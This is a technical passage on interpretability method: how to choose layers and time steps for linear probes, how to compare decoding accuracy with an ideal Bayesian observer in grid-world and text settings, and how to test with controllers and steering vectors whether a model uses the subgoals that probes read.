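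Even when the layer is chosen fairly, accuracy across all layers is more informative than accuracy at the best layer. The full curve can show a broad plateau, where the exact choice of layer hardly matters, or a fall in later layers that the best layer's accuracy wouldn't reveal. Each seed should be plotted separately. If accuracy jumps at layer 3 in half of the base models and at layer 4 in the other half, the average will show a gradual rise that no model has. Comparisons between checkpoints should use a fixed layer, since choosing a new one each time mixes changes in the model with changes in the choice of layer.

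For language models that reason at length, the experimenter also has to choose which tokens to probe. Dimofte and colleagues studied this choice by probing for the next move in language models that navigate grids. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20, but at every layer it was 12 to 16 percentage points higher at selected tokens than at random ones.

The researchers chose which points to probe by estimating which words the model was close to producing at each one and adding up the probability of words about direction. This score requires no labels and can also be used to choose a layer. For GPT-OSS-20B, this method led to layer 15, where a linear probe was 80.0% accurate, compared with 81.8% at the best layer, 17. This was not clearly better than picking a middle layer. The method also requires a vocabulary of meaningful words, which the grid-world base model lacks.

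If no single layer gives a good result, the next step is to train one probe on the joined vectors from all layers, as Random-Random-XOR required. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) compares joined layers with the middle and last layers in six language models, using probes that predict whether a task requires an outside tool. The scores below are AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking:

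| Model | All layers joined | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

Joined layers gave the highest decoding accuracy in all six models, while the order of the other two options varied. The probe in *How Much is Left?* also did better with joined layers than with any single layer.

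In the grid world, joining all seven vectors gives the probe 1,792 inputs and increases its weights from 1,024 to 7,168. The larger probe therefore needs to be tested on new episodes and compared with the same probe on an untrained network. High accuracy would show that the subgoal can be decoded linearly from the layers taken together, but not that any single layer could use it in that form. If accuracy is low, the subgoal could still be encoded nonlinearly or at other time steps, where attention can retrieve it.

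## How decoding accuracy changes over time steps

Kobayashi and colleagues report that the probe assigns more probability to the true subgoal as the demonstrator takes more actions in a grid-world episode. They see this as consistent with the theory of Ortega and colleagues, in which a well-trained predictor updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

A rising curve alone doesn't confirm the theory. An agent's direction of travel gradually reveals where it is heading, but the agent also eventually steps on a colour that belongs to only one subgoal. A model that used only the colours would therefore produce a rising curve too. To distinguish it from a model that uses direction, an experimenter has to know how fast the belief should rise.

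### Why the first steps should be uncertain

Suppose an episode has just begun and four subgoals are equally likely. Their first colours lie in these places, relative to the agent:

- A: three cells to the right
- B: two cells to the right and two up
- C: three cells up
- D: two cells to the left

There are no obstacles, and the demonstrator chooses with equal probability among the moves that shorten its path. An agent with subgoal A must therefore start by moving right. An agent with subgoal B can start by moving right or up, so its first move is right half the time. Agents with subgoals C and D never move right.

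If the agent moves right, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of that move. This gives 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 for A, 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 for B, and zero for the others. Dividing by the total, 3/8, gives 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Repeating the calculation for further moves to the right gives:

| Moves right so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
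| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two moves right, an agent with subgoal B would be directly below its colour and have to go up, so a third move right rules B out. That move also puts the agent on A's first colour, so a model that remembered only the colours visited could also identify the subgoal then. Only the direction of travel can justify the intermediate beliefs of 2/3 and 4/5.

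Across all four subgoals, the best possible guess is right 25% of the time before any move, 75% after one move, 88% after two and 100% after three. After one move, even a perfect probe would be wrong about every agent with subgoal B, because A or C is the better guess whichever way the agent starts. These agents account for all the errors at that point.

The exact numbers depend on how the demonstrator breaks ties. If it picks evenly among single moves, the belief in A after two moves right is 4/5. If it instead picks evenly among complete shortest routes, the belief is 6/7, because only one of the six routes to B begins with two moves right. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the demonstrator as a stochastic shortest-path policy, which fits either rule, so computing exact beliefs would require checking the code.

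The same method works for whole episodes. The ideal observer starts with a probability of 1/16 for each training task and multiplies it by the chance of every move so far:

P(task k | history) ∝ 1/16 × Πₛ πₖ(aₛ | o₁ … oₛ)

Here πₖ is the demonstrator's policy when its task is k. The probability of any task that would have required a different move or a different colour drops to zero. The belief in a subgoal is the sum of the probabilities of all tasks that currently have that subgoal. No readout based on the same history can be more accurate on average than the ideal observer, so the ideal observer's accuracy at each time step is an upper limit on the probe's average accuracy.

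The ceiling on decoding accuracy rises faster when the agents are more predictable. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict simulated agents from a few observations of their behaviour. The simplest agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. In one population, almost every agent strongly favoured one action. By Bayes' rule, an agent from this population that moves left once has about a 96% chance of moving left next time. In a population with more varied habits, the same observation raises the chance from 20% to only 25%. The networks' predictions were close to the exact Bayesian values for the population they had trained on. A probe's confidence can therefore be correct even if it rises slowly, when the agents are erratic.

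### What an average accuracy of 50% may mean

Kobayashi and colleagues do not report an ideal observer's accuracy for the grid world. A simpler benchmark is the rule based on the last colour visited, which ignores the agent's direction of travel and is right about 71% of the time. Its accuracy varies between the six legs of an episode, one for each colour the agent must reach:

| Leg | Possible subgoals | Accuracy ignoring direction | Accuracy using direction, if layouts resembled the example |
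|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 63% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 79% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 79% |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 71% | 87% |

The 71% figure assumes that all legs are equally long, that the tasks are equally common, and that the label changes as soon as the agent completes a subgoal. Equal length is a reasonable assumption when averaging over many episodes, because the program places the agent and the colours at random. The last column is only an illustration. In real layouts, the demonstrator often has to detour around walls and around colours that would end the episode if stepped on out of turn, and these detours change what its direction reveals.

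The best probes reach about 50%, and early uncertainty can't explain why they fall so far short of 71%. Legs 2, 4 and 6 make up half of all steps, and on those legs the last colour visited determines the subgoal. A probe that guesses at random on the other legs, and so is right 25% of the time, needs 75% on legs 2, 4 and 6 to average 50%. A probe that scores 42% on the other legs, which is possible from knowing the previous subgoal alone, needs only 58%. The best probes must therefore be wrong on at least a quarter of the steps in legs 2, 4 and 6.

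One possible reason is that the base model tracks the agent's progress poorly. To work out which colours the agent has visited, the model has to compare past positions with the layout. If it does this unreliably, or retrieves the information only when needed, the information will often be missing from the activations the probe reads.

Alternatively, the model may store the information in a form that doesn't match the labels. Predicting the next action requires the location the agent is heading to, but not the colour of the cell there. The activations might therefore encode "the target is in the top right corner" without encoding "the subgoal is 4–5". Colours change places between episodes, so a linear probe could not translate the location into a subgoal. Training a probe to predict the target's cell, with 49 labels instead of four, could test this.

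A further check is to compare the base model's own forecasts with the ideal observer's on legs 2, 4 and 6. If they match, including at junctions where different subgoals call for different moves, the model must be using information about the subgoal, and the 50% understates what it has inferred. If the model's forecasts are much worse there, the model itself probably lacks that information.

Some of the gap could also come from how the researchers averaged accuracy, which they do not describe. The probes' training loss sums over all time steps, but the accuracy might weight steps or episodes differently. Labelling the switch step with the old subgoal would change the result by only a few percentage points. Counting padding could change it more, but the published numbers make it unlikely that padding was counted. With about 28 real steps in a record of 100, treating padding as an error would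 limit even a perfect probe to 28%. If padding had its own easily recognised label, probes at layer 0 would score above 70%, but the early layers score about 30%.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

In the grid world, anyone who knows the tasks can see when the agent completes a subgoal. Text rarely marks such changes so clearly. Jerpelea steered a language model through eight hidden states as it wrote. Readers can't see the state changes in the resulting text, but an exact belief over the states can still be computed.

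Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. Jerpelea chose eight directions in its activations using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The eight features were unrelated to one another and hard to notice in the text. At every token, the state had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on the ring.

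The steering affected only the choice of the current token. Before each new token, the software processed the earlier text again without steering, so no trace of past states survived except in the words themselves. An ideal observer can therefore update its belief b after each token x with this formula:

bₜ(j) ∝ Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i) × Tᵢⱼ × pⱼ(xₜ | text so far)

Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and pⱼ is the probability that Gemma outputs the token when steered along direction j. Jerpelea estimates that each token provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the hidden state, so a typical token is weak evidence of that state.

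Jerpelea then trained a new 12-layer transformer, with 110 million parameters, on the text alone, without the hidden states or Gemma's probabilities. The linear regression on its best layer had an R² of 0.49 and identified the true state with an accuracy of 0.577. This is 71% of the way from random guessing (0.125) to the ideal observer's accuracy (0.762).

These accuracies are averages over all token positions, but they give a rough estimate of the delay in detecting a switch. About 0.95ⁿ of tokens come at least n tokens after the last switch. If every error occurred just after a switch and every later reading was correct, the ideal observer's accuracy would correspond to a delay of about five tokens, and the regression's to about ten. Real errors do not all fall just after a switch, but the comparison shows that even perfect inference would lag behind the hidden state.

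Two control models help show what the transformer had learned. One was trained on unsteered text from Gemma. The regression on its activations explained little of the variance in the ideal beliefs but still identified the state more often than chance, because the eight features also occur in ordinary writing. The other was trained on text steered with the same eight directions and the same 95% chance of staying in the current state, but each switch could lead to any of the other seven states. On the ring documents, the regression on this model's activations reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 0.52, so most of the main model's success did not depend on having learned the ring structure.

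Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference in R², about 0.08, to the main model having learned which states can follow which. Results on the tokens before each document's first switch support this. There is no previous state at that point, so having learned the ring gives no advantage, and the main model and the second control had indistinguishable results. If the control had been worse at detecting the eight features, it should have done worse on these tokens too.

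This is good evidence that a transformer trained on realistic text can combine new evidence with a belief carried over from earlier tokens. But the evidence covers only one writer, one set of directions and one pattern of switching, and Jerpelea did not test whether changing the belief in the activations changes the predictions.

### Inferring a destination from part of a route

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, measured how early a pedestrian's destination can be predicted from the route. They simulated pedestrians walking near-shortest routes to one of 24 places, such as cafés, classrooms and homes. Some pedestrians wrongly believed that certain places were closed. The researchers then had several models predict the destination from part of the route.

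Their Bayesian observer starts with a prior based on the places that the pedestrian visited before. It assumes that someone at place u with goal g moves to the next place v with a probability proportional to exp(−β × distance from v to g), so steps towards the goal are more likely. The learned models are neural networks that trained with the true destinations as labels, unlike a base model, which never sees them. One receives only the current route. The other also receives the pedestrian's earlier routes, and estimates the person's preferences and beliefs before predicting a destination. Their accuracies were:

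| Share of the route seen | Network with route only | Network with earlier routes | Bayesian observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23.5% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 28.0% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 30.2% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| 90% | 51.5% | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| 100% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

Halfway along the route, even a method designed for pedestrians who take near-shortest routes picks the wrong destination about two thirds of the time, because many destinations still fit the path so far. An accuracy of 35% is therefore close to the best anyone could expect at that point, though it would be poor at nine tenths of the route.

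The network with earlier routes slightly outperforms the Bayesian observer in the middle of the route, although no network could outperform a true ideal observer on average. Doering and colleagues call their observer an approximate upper bound because it has to estimate each pedestrian's preferences from past visits. The lead at the halfway point is only about seven of the 480 test routes, so chance may also play a part. A probe that clearly beats its upper bound suggests that the bound rests on a wrong assumption or that there is a data leak.

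Both networks infer the destination less accurately over the last 10% of the pedestrian's route, although more evidence can't make the task harder. The researchers attribute the drop to the networks' design, which dilutes the final step by averaging activations over all steps and gives no signal that the route has ended. The Bayesian observer doesn't have this problem, so comparing the networks' curves with the observer's makes the fault easy to see. A subgoal probe that averaged activations over a window of time steps could have the same problem.

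### Delay after a switch

When a grid-world agent completes subgoal 0–1, the ideal observer's belief shifts in a single step from 100% on 0–1 to 50% on each of the two subgoals that can follow. In Jerpelea's text, where switches are unmarked, the ideal observer needs several tokens to detect one. A decoding delay is therefore an error only if it is longer than the ideal observer's delay on the same data.

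Language models can take much longer to settle after a change. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of random numbers with an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. After 1,000 numbers, the average jumped to 700. The model's forecasts quickly centred on the new average, but they also became much more spread out, and the spread took about 300 tokens to return to the correct value. The activations followed a similar path, moving from one stable region to another through states of high uncertainty.

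After a switch between subgoals, it may be useful to measure a probe's confidence as well as its accuracy. A model might rank the right subgoal first almost at once, but take much longer to give it a high probability. A probe trained mostly on settled stretches of behaviour may also give unreliable readings while the activations are shifting from one subgoal to the next.

A model can even learn slow adaptation from its training data. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on random sequences whose rules never changed partway through. Each token was a pair of symbols, and each symbol followed its own table of transition probabilities. They then replaced both tables after 256 tokens without signaling the change. A Bayesian calculation that assumes fixed rules keeps counting the outdated evidence. It predicted that the change would still add 0.345 bits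 per token to the prediction loss after 1,024 tokens. The measured increase for the transformer was 0.350 bits.

Like the Bayesian calculation, the transformer was therefore slow because it had learned that the rules don't change. A grid-world base model trains on episodes that always contain two switches, so it should learn to discard the old subgoal. But its training data never contain demonstrators that change subgoal halfway to a colour, so a long delay would not be surprising if it were tested on them.

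The grid-world task list makes old information easy to detect. After 0–1, the next subgoal can only be 4–5 or 6–7, so any probability the probe still gives to 0–1 may come from traces of the old subgoal. Such traces can't explain probability on 2–3, which suggests that the activations don't encode the order of subgoals or that the probe is noisy. Plotting the two probabilities separately for the first few steps after each switch would show which error is more common and how quickly each fades.

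### Plotting accuracy from the last switch

Plotting average accuracy against time step works only for the first few steps, when every agent is pursuing its first subgoal. After that, the average mixes agents that are about to finish a subgoal with agents that have just started one. The ideal observer's accuracy in a single episode follows a sawtooth pattern, but averaging smooths it out because the switches come at different times in different episodes.

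Counting from the last switch keeps the pattern visible:

1. Give each step a number s, starting at zero when the agent completes the previous subgoal. For the first subgoal, start at the beginning of the episode.
2. Calculate the accuracy at each value of s, separately for the first subgoal and for later ones, because they start from base rates of 25% and 50%.
3. Add the ideal observer, the rule based on the last colour visited, and the layer 0 probe to the same plot.
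4. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes, since neighbouring steps are not independent.

A second plot should count the steps before and after the agent reaches the first colour of its current subgoal. Different kinds of information in the activations would produce different curves:

| What the probe can read | Before the first colour | After the first colour |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and colours visited | Rises gradually | Stays close to 100% |
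| Colours visited only | Flat | Jumps close to 100% |
| A fading memory of colours | Flat | Jumps, then declines |
| The current observation only | Flat | No jump |

Of these curves, only the fading memory could average about 50%, since the first two would average 71% or more and the last about 30%. But a gradual rise that levels off well below 100% could also average 50%, so a single average cannot show whether a model infers subgoals from movement. The average can also rise just because the walks between colours are longer. In the study by Doering and colleagues, the better network averages 38% over ten points along the route, but its accuracy at those points ranges from 14% to 59%.

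When time steps are counted from the last switch, short subgoals drop out of the plot early. In the worked example, an agent with subgoal D reaches its first colour after two moves, while an agent with subgoal B needs four. Later points on the curve therefore cover a different mix of agents, which may partly explain a rise in accuracy. Showing the number of cases at each point helps, as does repeating the plot with only subgoals that last at least, say, eight steps.

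Accuracy can also be replaced by a direct comparison with the ideal observer:

gap(s) = average of ln(ideal observer's probability for the true subgoal / probe's probability for it)

On average, the gap is zero if the probe reproduces the ideal belief and positive otherwise. Feder and Urbanke use the same kind of measure for next-token forecasts and calculate the difference within each sequence before averaging. This removes much of the noise, because an episode with an ambiguous route is hard for both the probe and the ideal observer. A constant gap as s grows suggests a general weakness in the model or the probe, while a gap that is large only just after a switch suggests slow updating.

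The experimenter must also decide whether to train one probe for all time steps or one for each. Kobayashi and colleagues use a single probe per layer. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains a separate linear probe at every step of a language-model agent's task, to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones by their activations. Separate probes can follow a representation that changes form over time, but each has less data, especially at late steps that few episodes reach. They can also learn which labels are common at a particular step, so each probe's accuracy must be compared with the base rate at its own step. If the agent writes out its reasoning, the experimenter must also choose where in a step to probe, since Arghal and colleagues got different readings before and after the reasoning.

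Testing each probe on the other time steps shows whether the model's encoding of the subgoal changes. If a probe trained on steps 1 to 5 works as well on steps 15 to 20 as one trained on those later steps, the model probably encodes the subgoal the same way throughout, and a rise in accuracy reflects better evidence about the subgoal. If the early probe fails on the later steps but the later probe succeeds, the encoding has changed, and a single probe for all steps will understate what the activations contain.

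## Testing whether the model uses the subgoal that the probe reads

A probe finds a correlation between activations and a label, which can exist even if nothing later in the network depends on it. In a corridor, for example, circuit sharing may make the subgoal readable even though it doesn't affect the next move. The probe may also be reading a by-product of something the model does use, such as the location of the next target.

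To test whether the model uses the subgoal, an experimenter can change the activations so that they represent a different one, let the rest of the network run, and check whether the behaviour changes to match. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026), a study of speech recognition, separates three claims, none of which implies the next: a probe can read a property from the activations, changing the activations can alter what probes read in later layers, and the change can affect the output.

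### One controller per subgoal

Kobayashi and colleagues intervened with small trained modules called controllers. A controller sits between two layers of the base model and changes the residual stream vector e at every time step:

e ← e + Ue

The model multiplies a trained matrix U by the current vector e, so the change depends on the situation, unlike the change from a fixed steering vector. In the grid world, U has rank 16. Multiplying by U computes 16 weighted sums of the entries in e, which set how much of each of 16 fixed directions to add. This requires 8,192 weights, compared with 65,536 for an unrestricted 256 by 256 matrix.

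The researchers trained one controller for each subgoal, using recordings labelled with the demonstrator's subgoal. At each step, they activated the controller for the true subgoal and adjusted its weights to make the demonstrator's next action more probable. They kept the base model frozen.

The researchers then let the controlled model act on the reserved task, which has six subgoals instead of three, in an order that never occurs in training. They activated the controllers in the right order and used the true labels to decide when to switch, so the controllers didn't have to recognise when a subgoal was complete.

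In the second environment, the four-legged "ant" robot moves on a 4 by 4 grid with four coloured cells and one wall. The base model sets the torque at each of the ant's eight joints, for up to 500 steps, instead of choosing among four moves. Each subgoal is a single colour, and the controllers are unrestricted matrices. The demonstrator is an agent that learned to walk by reinforcement learning and completes about 80% of the training tasks. The test task is 0-1-2-3. The training tasks have three colours each and never include 0 followed by 1, 1 followed by 2, or 2 followed by 3.

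In both environments, controllers near the middle of the network completed the new task at a high rate. Without controllers, sampling actions from the base model solves such tasks about once in a million attempts. This comparison is partly unfair, because the base model isn't told which task to do. But an agent that chose each of the six grid-world subgoals at random and carried them out perfectly would succeed once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. The base model's much lower rate fits the researchers' observation that it reproduces action sequences from its training data and does not try new combinations of subgoals.

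The controllers could not have learned the routes, because the right move towards colour 4 depends on where colour 4, the agent and the walls are, and a linear update cannot compute that move for every layout. The base model must therefore do most of the route-finding, and it can do so when the subgoals come in an unfamiliar order.

### Why control works best in the middle

Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the test with controllers at different layers and with base models of different depths. Control worked best when the controller was near the middle of the model, although in the grid world the probe could read the subgoal from the middle up to the last layer.

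They explain the difference by how much computation remains after the controller acts. A subgoal covers many time steps, and the model needs several layers to turn it into a single move. A controller in the middle layers can supply the subgoal and leave the later layers to compute the move. After the last layer, only the output step remains, so a controller there would have to choose the move almost by itself.

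This explains why late controllers do worse, but not why early ones do. Later layers may still infer a subgoal from the agent's earlier movements, and this estimate may compete with the one from the controller. An experimenter could test this by training probes on the later layers while an early controller is active and checking which subgoal the probes read.

### What the controllers leave open

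The controllers and the probes are trained separately, and nothing makes a controller act along the directions that the probe reads. It may use a different representation of the subgoal, or add a signal that never occurs during ordinary prediction. Nadaf's function vectors can steer a model even where his probes fail to decode the answer, which suggests that steering and decoding are not equivalent.

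The grid-world results therefore establish that a probe can partly read the subgoal and that a controller can direct the model towards one, but not that the model uses what the probe reads. The probe could be detecting a by-product while the controller changes the representation that the model uses.

Two further experiments could connect the results. The first would run the existing probes on later layers while a controller is active and check whether their output matches the commanded subgoal. The second would restrict the controller's changes to the directions that affect the probe's output. These directions span three dimensions, because the output depends only on the differences between the probe's four columns of weights. If the controller still worked under this restriction, it would probably be using the same representation as the probe.

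### Finding subgoals without labels

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a system that received no subgoal labels. It uses a second network, the metacontroller, which reads the base model's activations for a whole recorded episode, including later steps. For each step it proposes a code z̃ of eight numbers, and a switch β between 0 and 1 determines how much of the proposal to adopt:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

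The metacontroller then converts z into a controller matrix U. Its training loss favours accurate prediction of the demonstrator's actions and penalises codes that carry a lot of information. Although the loss doesn't directly penalise frequent switching, β settled close to 0 for most steps and jumped to about 1 when the demonstrator changed subgoal.

This worked only when the base model was frozen. When the researchers trained the base model and the metacontroller together, the system usually switched once at the start of the episode and then kept the same code. Pretraining had apparently produced activations that reflected the division into subgoals, and joint training did not preserve or create that structure. This is evidence for a representation of subgoals that does not depend on the probe. But the metacontroller has access to the rest of the episode, so its accurate timing doesn't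 show that the base model detects each change as it happens.

To test what the codes meant, the researchers let the ant move under randomly sampled codes and recorded which code was active when it reached a particular colour. They then applied these codes in new layouts. Switching at step 30 to the code for a colour, sometimes while the ant was heading elsewhere, raised the rate of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. In another test, they applied the code for colour 1 just after the ant had reached colour 0, an order that did not occur in training. The success rate rose from 10% to 24%.

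The codes thus have some meaning outside the situations they came from, but the ant still failed most of the time. The gain is also relative to no intervention. Testing a random code of the same size would show how much of that gain came from making the ant change course, whatever the destination.

### Changing a decoded plan in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran the more direct test that is missing from the grid world. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they decoded the plan of an agent playing the puzzle game Sokoban, then used the probe's weights to change that plan.

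In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. It performs three rounds of computation before each move, and each layer's memory has 32 numbers for each square of the board. Unlike the grid-world base model, the agent doesn't predict a demonstrator, so any plan in its activations is its own.

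Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two properties of each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property is labelled up, down, left, right or never. The smallest probe reads only the 32 numbers for the square itself and has 160 weights. A larger one also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. They trained the probes on data from 3,000 episodes and tested them on data from 1,000 others.

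The researchers trained the same probes on the raw observation as a baseline, and the probes on the agent's memory did far better. Including the neighbouring squares helped the baseline a lot but made little difference to the memory probes, so the agent seems to store its plan for each square at the matching position in its memory. When the researchers gave the agent 15 extra rounds of computation by making it stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later behaviour more and more accurately.

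For the intervention, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box, with 25 original designs of each kind and their rotations and reflections. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with random vectors scaled to a similar length:

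| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 56% success rate for the box should be compared with the 31.5% that random vectors achieved at the same layer. The effects of random vectors also varied widely. For the agent's path, the standard deviation across five sets of random vectors was between 33 and 38 percentage points, so a single random control could have been very misleading.

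The decoded plans changed along with the behaviour. In examples Bush and colleagues show, probes read a plan for the long route four steps after the intervention began. Adding a probe's vector to a square automatically changes what the probe reads there, so a new reading at that square is weak evidence that the agent formed a new plan. Changes at squares the researchers did not alter are better evidence.

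The researchers also saved a copy of the agent after every million steps of experience, up to 50 million. Copies whose plans were easier to decode tended to solve more additional levels when given time to think. This correlation would be weak evidence alone, but together with the interventions it makes a strong case that this agent uses the plans the probes read. It doesn't settle whether a next-token predictor uses its estimate of someone else's subgoal in the same way.

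### Reading and steering at different layers

In Sokoban, decoding accuracy hardly varied between layers, but interventions on the box's path succeeded 56% of the time at the first layer and 81% at the last, so decoding accuracy alone would not have identified the best layer for the intervention. Several studies from 2026 report larger mismatches between decoding accuracy and intervention success.

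In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in three models that process text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions and steered the models towards writing with a particular emotion. Bourrel and colleagues made a similar comparison in speech-recognition models, with the speaker's gender or age as the label. As a share of the network's depth, the best layers were:

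| Model and label | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | 100% | 74% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, emotion | 81% | 48% |
| MiniCPM-o, emotion | 29% | 54% |
| Whisper, speaker's gender | 38% | 96% |
| HuBERT, speaker's age | 54% | 50% |

The gaps in the first three rows are 7, 10 and 9 layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works best after the model has formed a stable representation of the emotion but before its next word is fixed. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion typically entered the model's top 50 candidates at layer 23, a few layers after the best point for steering. This resembles the explanation for the grid world, where a late controller leaves too little computation to turn a subgoal into a move.

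Their headline figure, that steering in the right place is 26 times as effective, exaggerates how much the choice of layer matters, because it compares steering at four layers at once with steering only at the last layer. Steering only at layer 18 raised the measured probability of joy by 0.15, about seven times the 0.02 increase from steering at the last layer. A random direction also raised it by 0.02 at the last layer.

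The gap between the best layer for probing and the best layer for steering can also be misleading. In Qwen, steering worked best at layer 20, where the probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy, so probing the last layer instead made little difference. In MiniCPM-o, the two best layers come in the opposite order from those in the other two models, but steering four of its layers together had no clear effect, so the position of its steering peak may mean little.

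When a probe is accurate at every layer, its accuracy is especially unhelpful for finding where the model uses the information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although interventions had most of their effect around layer 5. Billa (2026) found in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that a trained probe scored above 93% at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering the early layers had no effect.

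Billa had more success with a different method. He applied the model's unembedding matrix to the vectors at each layer and counted how often the correct next token ranked first. For four of five kinds of question, the layer with the highest score was the best or very nearly the best place to steer. These layers were near the end of the network. The method suits questions with a one-word answer, such as the capital of a country, because steering only has to make one token more likely. A subgoal has no output token of its own and may lead to any of the four moves, so the method does not apply directly to the grid world.

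In some cases, a layer's probe accuracy is a good guide to how well steering works there. In HuBERT, the best layers for reading and for steering the speaker's age were only one apart, and layers with more accurate probes tended to be better for steering (a rank correlation of 0.64). For gender in Whisper, however, the correlation was almost exactly zero.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, report a more general counterexample. They steered three language models along the difference between the average activations for two kinds of answer. To choose a layer, they measured how well the two kinds separate along that same direction:

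d′ = distance between the two averages / typical spread within each group

For multiple-choice questions about five behaviours, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the best result raised the median to 97%. For longer answers, trying three layers gave medians of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens the researchers used to compute the direction.

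These findings are compatible with the mismatches elsewhere. A probe can use any direction that separates the labels, including one that later layers ignore, whereas d′ describes the direction that the experimenter will add. d′ can also keep rising after a probe has reached 100% accuracy. Hundia and colleagues considered only layers 10 to 31, which excludes the early layers where Billa's probe was so misleading. The grid-world model has only seven places to intervene, so it is safer to try them all.

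### Changes that disappear in later layers

Later layers may cancel a change made to one layer. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict how happy, sad or frightening the model would rate a story as it unfolded. Adding a probe's weight vector at a single layer had little effect on the ratings because later layers cancelled the change. Adding probe vectors at seven layers together changed the ratings, and so did changing a single layer along the difference between average activations.

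A probe's direction can differ from the difference between averages. As a simplified example, suppose one entry of the residual stream holds a subgoal signal plus noise, and another holds the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But the subgoal affects only the first entry, so the difference between the averages points along (1, 0). Pushing along the probe's weights also changes the second entry, which can produce a combination of values that later layers rarely receive and may respond to unpredictably.

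Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, found a similar loss in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe at layer 0 could read what fraction of the task remained (R² = 0.95). The researchers then shifted the activations to make the task seem 20% further along, using this formula:

z ← z + (Δ / ‖w‖²) w

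Here w is the probe's weight vector and Δ is the desired change in its output. The shift changes the output by exactly Δ at that layer, but the outputs of probes on later layers did not change. The robot's actions did not start to resemble those from later in the task either.

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is readable but not steerable. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the layer 0 probe was a poor candidate for steering. Its output barely changed when they changed the object named in the instruction, so it was probably relying on the images alone. They retrained a probe at layer 10 to respond to the instruction, but report no steering experiment with it.

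Even a change that lasts through later layers may have little effect on behaviour. Bourrel and colleagues tried to reduce errors for groups of speakers that speech-recognition models transcribe poorly. In Wav2Vec2, an intervention raised the share of recordings that the next layer's probe assigned to the target group from 8% to 99.9%. By the last layer, the share had fallen to about 40%, and transcription became slightly worse. In Whisper, the share was still 96.5% at the last layer after a similar intervention, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points. Probing later layers can therefore help diagnose why an intervention failed, but confirming that one worked requires measuring behaviour.

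### Testing a subgoal probe

Before using a subgoal probe for an intervention, an experimenter should check that it responds correctly to a change in the input. In the grid world, they can take a recorded episode and swap colours 4 and 5 with 6 and 7 throughout, leaving every move unchanged. A route towards colour 4 becomes a route towards colour 6, so the probe's reading should change from 4–5 to 6–7. A probe that fails this test, like the robot probe at layer 0, is a poor choice.

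The intervention should then use the probe's own weights. If u_new and u_old are the columns for the commanded subgoal and the current one, the direction is v = u_new − u_old, and the change is:

e ← e + (c / ‖v‖²) v

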